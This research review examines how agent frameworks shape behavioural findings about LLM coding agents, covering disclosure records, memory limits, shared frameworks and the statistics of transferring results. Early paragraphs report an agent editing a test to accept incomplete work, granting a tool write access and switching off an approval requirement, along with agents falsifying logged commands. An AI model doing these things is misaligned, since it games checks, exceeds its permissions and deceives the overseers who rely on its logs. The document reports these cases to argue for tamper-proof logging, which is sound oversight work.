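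Gertler and colleagues list a component only if it recurs across systems, has its own mechanism or way of failing, and could plausibly affect capability, safety, auditability or cost. For example, they separate sandboxing from permissions because an agent can delete files it should have left alone without leaving its sandbox, and a single entry for "security" would hide that this is a permissions failure. They would revise the list if independent researchers could not apply it consistently, and that consistency still needs to be tested.

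The Harness Card's most serious gap for behavioural findings is that it has no field for instructions. Small changes in wording altered both bias scores and reward hacking in the experiments described earlier. The portable specification covers instructions but, unlike the Harness Card, doesn't explicitly include the format of error messages. That format matters to anyone who counts errors by searching for typical phrases. Neither list covers how researchers counted a behaviour, because both are mainly meant to describe the system. A behavioural report therefore has to add its own definitions of a turn, a test or an error.

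Records of changes are useful because some agents can edit their own tools and settings. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that first edits a test so that it accepts incomplete work, then gives a new tool write access, and finally turns off the approval requirement for that tool. Each change might look minor, but together they weaken the checks and expand what the agent can do. A description of the framework at release would not include any of them. Gertler and colleagues propose recording the framework as released, which parts may change, the configuration at the start of a run, each important change, and the configuration and outcome at the end.

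An agent that can turn off an approval may also be able to leave that change out of the log, so the log has to be kept somewhere the agent can't write to. Even a log kept there can be wrong. After the July incident at OpenAI, an independent investigation found that agents had shared techniques for making the recorded commands differ from those they ran. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained such falsification, all of it small in scale. Behaviour metrics come from the same logs, so a report should also explain how its authors know that the recorded actions took place.

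### Memory limits

Some settings outside the framework also affect an agent's behaviour. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic reports that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed each agent's container that amount, but killed the container as soon as it used more. The leaderboard's provider let containers exceed it temporarily.

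Anthropic measured the effect by running the same Claude model in the same framework under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount reduced infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit altogether reduced errors by only another 1.6 percentage points but raised the success rate by almost 4, because agents with more memory could use approaches that had been impossible before. In total, the success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement.

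One task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some LLMs start by installing a large set of Python libraries, while others write the mathematics from scratch. When the memory limit is tight, the installation exceeds it before the agent has written any of its solution. A study with that limit could find that installing large libraries predicts failure, while a study with a generous limit might find no such link, even with the same LLM and framework.

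The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, which provides most of the evidence on transfer. On 227 problems with ten attempts each, increasing memory fivefold raised the success rate by only 1.54 percentage points. Memory limits are therefore unlikely to explain the large differences between frameworks on SWE-bench, but they could explain a small one.

Anthropic recommends separately specifying the memory a container is guaranteed and the limit at which it is killed, because a single figure such as "4 GB" could mean either. The portable specification includes resource limits, but the Harness Card's minimum fields cover only time and steps, not memory. The date and time of the runs may also be worth recording. Anthropic's staff noticed, without formally measuring it, that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model's API responds more slowly when it is busy.

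### One framework for everyone?

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, propose instead that researchers who compare models run them all in a common framework. It would standardise how the software calls the model, stores the history and reads the model's tool calls. Benchmarks could still choose their own tasks and tools, and companies could design their products as they liked. Zhu and colleagues compare this to a wind tunnel, which lets engineers compare two wings under the same conditions even though it doesn't reproduce real flight. A common framework would remove some accidental differences, such as whether the parser repairs a stray comma in a tool call or counts it as a failure.

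*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) shows the benefits of shared infrastructure. The researchers tested nine models on nine benchmarks with the same evaluation software, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. The tests cost about $40,000. Previously, only two of the benchmarks had results for four or more of the models in the same framework. The shared logs also revealed that one framework's built-in examples included actual benchmark tasks, which had made its results invalid.

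The leaderboard's software accepts different agent frameworks, so Kapoor and colleagues could also compare a general-purpose framework with specialised ones. The specialised framework did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, but the general-purpose one was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons. On a set of web-browsing tasks, Claude models did better in a framework called Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct, so choosing either as the common framework would have favoured one company's models.

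Zhu and colleagues accept that a controlled test is less realistic, but they compare it to a written exam and argue that a candidate who fails is unlikely to succeed in practice. The leaderboard's results cast doubt on this argument, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved twice as many SWE-bench tasks in SWE-agent as in the general-purpose framework. Kapoor and colleagues built that framework with smolagents, the software that Zhu and colleagues recommend as the reference for everyone.

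A common framework would make behavioural comparisons between models cleaner, but it would provide no evidence about transfer, because every result would come from one framework. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept either a fixed framework or a crossed design with at least two models and two frameworks, using the same tasks, limits and grading. A study could combine the two by using the common framework and a quite different one in a crossed design.

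### What happened with mice

Biologists have already tested how far standardisation can go. For *Genetics of Mouse Behavior* (1999), Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek gave eight strains of mice the same six tests in laboratories in Albany, Edmonton and Portland. The strains correspond to models and the laboratories to frameworks. They matched the equipment, food, bedding, lighting and the mice's ages, and even started on the same day at the same local time.

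The laboratories still got different results. One strain lacked a receptor for the brain chemical serotonin. In a maze in Portland, these mice were more active than the comparison strain. In Edmonton they were about equally active, and in Albany they were, if anything, less active. A paper from Portland alone would have reported that the missing receptor made mice more active, which neither of the other laboratories found.

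Large differences were much more consistent. In all three laboratories, one strain strongly preferred alcohol to water and another avoided alcohol. In *Different data from different labs* (2003), Wahlsten and others report that most of the larger differences between strains appeared in all three laboratories, but they doubt that laboratories could ever be similar enough to guarantee identical results. Crabbe and colleagues recommend repeating small effects locally before drawing conclusions from them. The evidence on model rankings suggests the same for agents, since a change of framework is much more likely to reverse a small gap between models than a large one.

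Researchers also found it hard to predict which conditions would matter. Shipping mice from a supplier had almost no effect on their behaviour, though many researchers had believed it would. The experimenter in Edmonton was allergic to mice and wore a respirator throughout, which nobody had planned for and which may have affected the animals. This is a reason to record more about a framework than seems necessary at the time.

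Hanno Würbel, an animal-welfare researcher, used the term "standardization fallacy" for the belief that strict control makes results reproducible. *The standardization fallacy* (2021), by Voelkl, Würbel and colleagues, explains that keeping conditions constant makes an effect easier to detect but can also produce a result that holds only under those conditions.

In *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues (2018) used simulations to estimate how much this matters. They started from 50 studies of whether cooling reduces brain damage after a stroke in rodents, and treated the average effect across all 50 as the true effect. Each simulated study had 24 animals. When all the animals came from one laboratory, the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 48% of the time. Dividing the same number of animals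 between two laboratories raised this to 73%, and between four, to 87%. Using more animals from a single laboratory lowered the percentage, because the interval narrowed around that laboratory's own result.

The original studies also differed in species and procedures, so these figures reflect more than the choice of laboratory. But adding tasks in a single framework has the same drawback for behavioural effects as for model rankings.

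Varying the turn limit and the randomness setting in one framework is probably a poor substitute for adding a second framework, by analogy with a study of laboratory mice. In *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior*, Richter, Garner and colleagues (2011) varied the age of the mice and the objects in their cages in each of six laboratories. This tended to make the results more reproducible, but the effect was too weak to make up for the large differences between laboratories.

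Standardisation is still useful. *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior* cites a study of drug effects in mice in which using the same protocol everywhere substantially reduced the differences between laboratories. Standardisation should work even better for agents, because people can copy software exactly, unlike a laboratory. But exact copying also makes the fallacy easier to commit. If ten teams got the same result with the same framework, it would look like strong confirmation even though nobody had tried another framework.

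Copying the framework doesn't guarantee an identical configuration either. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without changing its name. Some services that resell model access also run the same model at different numerical precisions. A report should therefore include the provider and the dates of the runs.

### Objections to disclosure

Companies may not want to reveal how their frameworks work, but Gertler and colleagues argue that public records don't need to include source code or private prompts. A company could publish a structured summary and keep the originals for authorised auditors, along with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. They point to the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, as evidence that partial disclosure can make software easier to audit.

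A hash can show whether two studies used the same instructions, but not whether those instructions tell the agent to run tests. A company reporting a behavioural finding should at least describe in ordinary words any instruction that bears on the behaviour. This would reveal little of commercial value, and without it readers can't tell whether the behaviour came from the model or the prompt.

According to Gertler and colleagues, existing laws do not prescribe a common record of the framework. The EU AI Act requires technical documentation and automatic logs for high-risk systems, and a Colorado law requires documentation for some systems that help make important decisions about people. California and South Korea also have transparency rules. Gertler and colleagues expect more from leaderboards that require disclosure for entry and from institutions that require it before they buy a system.

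Another objection is that frameworks change so often that any description soon goes out of date. Zhu and colleagues propose numbering each release of their common framework, labelling every result with that number, and avoiding direct comparisons between releases. Such labels would help with other frameworks too, because readers could look up what had changed since the study. Gertler and colleagues recommend generating the description automatically from the configuration, since people tend to forget to update a separate document. This will take some work because, judging by its public documentation, Claude Code doesn't automatically produce the records they call for of a run's start, changes and end.

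The main limitation of disclosure is that it doesn't make a finding transfer. An accurate description can even mislead. If a team tries ten frameworks and publishes only the one with the best result, readers of a complete Harness Card for that framework won't learn about the other nine. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure alone may not prevent this kind of selection. A report should list every framework tried and give the effect in each. Even then, disclosure only helps others judge where the finding might hold, and they still need results from other frameworks to find out whether it does.

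### A sample entry

Psychologists have a similar problem when they study one group of people and want to draw conclusions about others. In 2017, Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay proposed that every empirical paper include a statement of "constraints on generality", in which the authors specify the people, materials and procedures for which they expect the result to hold, and give their reasons. The table applies this idea to an invented finding about agents.

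| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Runs with a test after the last edit succeed more often than other runs on the same task. This is an association; we did not check whether telling agents to test would help. |
| Model | Model A, version of 14 September 2026, through its developer's API with default settings. Runs took place on 1–9 October 2026. |
| Frameworks | P 2.3.1, Q 0.9.4 and R 5.0. We tried no others. |
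| Instructions and tools | P's instructions advise testing before submission; Q's and R's do not mention it. R runs the project's tests after every edit and shows the model the results. |
| Context | 200,000 tokens. P and R summarise old steps; Q keeps the full history. |
| Limits | 100 model calls per run. Each container has 4 GB of guaranteed memory, a kill limit of 12 GB and no internet access. |
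| Changes during runs | None. The agents had no write access to the framework's files or settings. |
| Tasks | 200 bug fixes in Python projects, with ten attempts per task in each framework. |
| Metric | A test is any command from the model that executes the project's code or tests. Tests that R starts automatically do not count. |
| Effect | Difference in success rate between runs with and without a final test, averaged over tasks that have both kinds. P: +9 points (95% interval 4 to 14). Q: +6 (1 to 11). R: −1 (−6 to 4). |
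| Expected scope | We expect a positive effect in frameworks where the model decides when to test. We do not expect one where the framework tests every edit, because the model already has the results. We thought of this explanation after seeing the results from R. |
| Unknown | Other models, other programming languages, and projects without existing tests. |

The entry gives the three effects separately because their average would be of little use. The average is +4.7 points, but τ is about 4.5 and there are only three frameworks, so the 95% prediction interval runs from −18 to +28. The expected scope is more helpful, although it rests on an explanation the authors have not yet tested. A developer can check whether a framework tests every edit automatically and, if it does, has a specific reason not to rely on the finding there.

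## How can a finding be checked before it is used in a new framework?

Even a very good report can only help a developer judge where a finding is likely to hold. Suppose a developer has read that runs with many errors tend to fail, and wants to save money by stopping such runs early in a different framework. Before using the rule, the developer should check that errors are counted the same way in the published study's logs and their own, decide exactly what has to transfer, measure the effect in their own runs, and combine the result with published results.

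### Does the metric mean the same thing?

The easiest way to check an error count is to read some of the turns it is based on. A random sample may contain very few errors, so a better sample is perhaps 50 turns that the program counted as errors, to find false alarms, and 50 that it didn't, to find missed errors.

For metrics based on types of action, the developer should also check what share of actions the program couldn't classify. In Ma and colleagues' data, this share was at most 5% for 122 of 132 configurations, but it was 65% for one agent, which they left out of their analysis of action types. Their published toolkit reads the log formats of all 43 frameworks they studied, so some developers won't need to write a parser.

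Two studies can define a measure differently even when they give it the same name. Ma and colleagues find errors by searching for typical phrases, while *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses exit codes, the numbers that commands return when they finish. A nonzero code usually means failure, but the search command `grep` also returns a nonzero code when it finds nothing. If a developer counted every nonzero code as an error, an agent that searches a lot would seem to make many mistakes.

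Chen and colleagues also count test files, which they identify by filename. GPT-5.2 wrote a test file in only 2.4% of tasks, but this does not show that it rarely tested, because it could also run the project's existing tests or check its code with a short command.

### What exactly has to transfer?

*Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023), a paper on generalising results in the social sciences, distinguishes generalising the size of an effect from generalising only its sign, which requires weaker assumptions. A developer who only wants to flag suspicious runs for human review can start with the sign. The developer also needs the size to judge whether the savings from stopping those runs would outweigh the losses.

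The threshold in a rule such as "stop after ten errors" should also come from runs in the new framework, because typical run lengths differ so much between frameworks. The developer should count errors only up to the point where the rule would act, such as after 20 turns. Most published effects are based on the whole run, including errors that happen after the agent has to decide.

Another check is whether the finding compares different agents or runs of the same agent. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.68 across 19 agents. But each of the agents they examined more closely started editing at about the same point regardless of the size of the fix. Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately, while Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands waited nine or ten steps. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect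 differences between models, and a developer can't use it to predict which runs of one agent are likely to fail.

### How many local runs?

If about half of N runs succeed, the standard error of the rank-biserial correlation is approximately

s = √(4/(3N))

A test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level when the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors from zero. This gives N ≈ 10.5/r². As a rough guide to cost, Chen and colleagues spent about $1,600 on 2,000 runs in mini-SWE-agent, or 80 cents per run.

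| True effect (r) | Runs needed | Cost at 80 cents per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 (the average for number of turns) | about 100 | $80 |
| 0.15 | about 465 | $370 |
| 0.05 | about 4,200 | $3,400 |

It would rarely make sense to do as many runs as the last row requires, because an effect of 0.05 is too weak to be useful for most decisions. All the rows require more runs if successes and failures are unbalanced. An agent that solves 80% of its tasks needs about 1.6 times as many runs as one that solves half.

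The formula assumes that each run is on a different task. We learn less about new tasks from ten attempts at each of ten tasks than from one attempt at each of 100. However, to rule out task difficulty as the explanation, we need repeated attempts at tasks that the agent solves only some of the time, which may take many more runs than the table shows.

### Combining local and published results

Suppose that in 100 local runs, the correlation between a lower error rate and success is +0.20, with a standard error of 0.115. The 95% interval is then −0.03 to +0.43. The published effects can help narrow this interval. Ma and colleagues' average effect for error rate is +0.006, and the standard deviation of the true effects across configurations (τ) is about 0.08.

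Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the local estimate and the published mean. The weight of the local estimate is

w = τ²/(τ² + s²) = 0.0064/(0.0064 + 0.0133) = 0.32

The combined estimate is therefore 0.32 × 0.20 + 0.68 × 0.006, or about +0.07, with a standard error of s√w, or 0.066. The local estimate of 0.20 shrinks this much because it is noisy and because true effects that large on error rate appear to be rare.

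The table compares this result with those from a larger sample and a different metric. For the number of turns, the published mean is +0.32 and τ is about 0.17.

| Metric and local sample | Local estimate | Combined estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower error rate, 100 runs | +0.20 | +0.07 | −0.06 to +0.20 |
| Lower error rate, 500 runs | +0.20 | +0.14 | +0.06 to +0.23 |
| Fewer turns, 100 runs | +0.20 | +0.24 | +0.05 to +0.43 |

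With 100 runs, the effect on error rate has roughly an 85% chance of being positive, so its sign is still uncertain. The same local result is enough to establish the sign for number of turns, because almost all the published effects on turns are positive.

These calculations assume that the new framework is comparable to the published ones. A developer with an unusual framework should use a larger τ to give the local data more weight. Doubling τ to 0.16 would raise the first combined estimate to +0.13, with an interval from −0.05 to +0.32.

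### Is the effect large enough to use?

Even if the developer collects 500 runs and gets the combined estimate of +0.14, stopping runs with many errors may be a bad idea. Suppose that half of 100 runs would succeed, and that error rates are roughly normally distributed among both successes and failures. The 20 runs with the most errors would include about 12 failures and 8 successes. Stopping these runs would save the cost of finishing them, but lose about eight solved tasks.

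Restarting the stopped runs would recover some of those tasks. But it would solve more tasks overall only if more than 40% of the new attempts succeeded, because 40% of the stopped runs would have succeeded if allowed to continue. Even an agent with a 50% success rate might fall short of that, since the stopped runs are probably on harder tasks than average.

The developer can estimate the losses from logs of completed runs by marking where the rule would have stopped a run and counting how many of the marked runs went on to succeed. Testing how a restarted run would have gone, or what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently, requires an experiment because the logs don't contain that information.

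### Would enforcing the behaviour help?

In Chen and colleagues' original runs, DeepSeek v3.2 solved 63% of tasks when it wrote a test file (277 of 442) and 40% when it didn't (23 of 58). This correlation might mislead a developer into concluding that the test files caused many of the successes.

Chen and colleagues then ran the same tasks with instructions not to write test files, which reduced the share of runs that included a test file from 88% to 15%. If test files had raised the success rate by 23 points, this should have lowered the overall rate by about 17 points. It fell by only 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 5.8 to a gain of 2.2. Perhaps DeepSeek tends to write test files for tasks that are easier to solve. It could still check its code in other ways, so the experiment doesn't show that testing in general is useless.

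They ran similar experiments with three other models:

| | Instruction | Runs with a test file | Tasks solved (of 500) | 95% interval for the change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 2% → 96% | 359 → 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 62% → 98% | 371 → 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 98% → 30% | 317 → 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 |
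| DeepSeek v3.2 | Don't write tests | 88% → 15% | 300 → 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 |

None of the changes in success rate is statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that test files make no difference. Kimi's interval includes a loss of more than six points, which many developers would consider too much even though the new instructions cut its input tokens by 49%. All these runs used mini-SWE-agent, so the results might not transfer to other frameworks.

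In Ma and colleagues' 14-task experiment, searching again after an error raised the number of solved tasks from two to three, but the experiment was much too small to show whether searching again helps. Plain reruns changed 13% of outcomes in Liu and Han's study, and at that rate about two of the 14 would change by chance. If a fifth of outcomes differed between the two conditions, detecting a gain of this size (seven percentage points) would take about 300 paired tasks. Ma and colleagues call the experiment underpowered and recommend using hundreds of paired tasks per framework.

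Larger experiments can detect much smaller effects. *Wink* (2026) reports a live A/B test of coding agents with and without an automatic system for correcting misbehaviour. With the system, 5.07% of tool calls failed, compared with 5.29% without it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0096). Fewer failed calls wouldn't necessarily help users, but engineers also had to intervene 4.2% less often per session. A developer testing a rule should likewise measure both the behaviour the rule is supposed to change and an outcome that matters in itself.

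### Testing a rule in several frameworks

A developer only needs to know whether a rule works in one framework, but a researcher who wants to recommend it to others has to test it in several. The choice of frameworks matters more than their number. Egami and Hartman recommend "purposive variations", deliberately including conditions where the effect is likely to be smaller or larger than in the target setting. If the effect is positive in all of these conditions, and the effect in the target setting lies within the range of those effects, it must be positive there too.

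For the rule about errors, the frameworks should differ in whatever might change what an error means. For example, one could tell the agent to reproduce each bug, which causes errors on purpose, while another does not. One could reject edits with syntax errors while another saves them. Three popular frameworks that handle errors the same way would be a poor choice, however many runs they provided. The range assumption can also fail if the target framework handles errors in a way that none of the tested frameworks do.

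In the simplest test, the researcher calculates a one-sided p-value for each framework. This is the probability of a result at least as strong in the predicted direction if the true effect were zero. If every p-value is below 0.05, the researcher can conclude that the sign of the effect generalises within the range, without correcting for multiple tests. But a noisy result from one framework is enough to make the test inconclusive.

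Egami and Hartman therefore also use a "partial conjunction" test to check whether the effect is positive in at least one framework, at least two, and so on. They sort K p-values from smallest to largest, then multiply the smallest by K, the next by K − 1, and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, they raise it to match. Their example starts with p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.06 from three outcomes, but the method works the same way for three frameworks.

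| Positive effect in | Adjusted p-value | If the p-values are independent |
|---|---|---|
| At least one framework | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| At least two | 0.08 | 0.017 |
| All three | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The last column uses a more powerful method from the appendix to *Elements of External Validity*. It supports a positive effect in at least two frameworks, while the general method supports one in only one framework. But the more powerful method needs independent results, so researchers who use it should give each framework different tasks. Even if the effect is positive in two of the three frameworks, the target framework may be more like the third.

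The number of frameworks still matters, as it does for model rankings. With a τ of 0.08 and 1,200 runs in total, the standard error of the average effect across frameworks is about 0.087 with one framework, 0.052 with four and 0.041 with twelve. But with twelve, each framework would have only 100 runs, too few to establish whether a weak effect is positive or negative in any one of them. The appendix describes the same trade-off and advises researchers to prioritise including enough variation.

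Researchers should run the same two or more models in each framework to see whether the effect changes with the framework, the model or the specific combination of the two.

A prediction test shows whether the results would have helped someone with a new framework. The researcher leaves out all the runs from one framework, predicts its effect from the others and compares the prediction with the actual result, then repeats this for each framework. Leaving out random runs is easier but doesn't test how well the results predict a new framework's effect. When Bulut predicted the success rates of 166 SWE-bench submissions in this way, neither the model nor the framework was new in 60 cases, and both were new in only 23. In 36 of the 60 cases, the model and framework had not appeared together in the data used for prediction. Bulut's predictions for these 36 were off by an average of 7.4 points,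 no better than averaging the same model's other results (7.2 points). Ma and colleagues have published the effect sizes for each configuration, so researchers could try predicting behavioural effects for whole frameworks without new runs.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

If a rule holds in framework A but not in B, the researcher can look for the cause by changing one component at a time. Ma and colleagues suggest varying the instructions, tools, turn limit and context handling separately. For example, the researcher could give B the instructions from A and change nothing else. If the rule then holds in B, the instructions are probably at least part of the cause.

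Comparing two effects takes more runs than measuring one, because both estimates contain noise. Detecting a difference of 0.15 between two versions of a framework requires about 930 runs of each. The researcher should run both versions over the same period, with the same framework release and model provider. Chen and colleagues compared their new runs with published ones, some of which used an older release of mini-SWE-agent or a different provider, so they could not attribute the differences to the instructions alone.

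A component may also affect behaviour only in combination with another. For example, an instruction to run tests after every edit may do nothing in a framework that already runs them automatically. If copying A's instructions into B has no effect, the researcher should also try B's instructions in A before ruling out the instructions as the cause.
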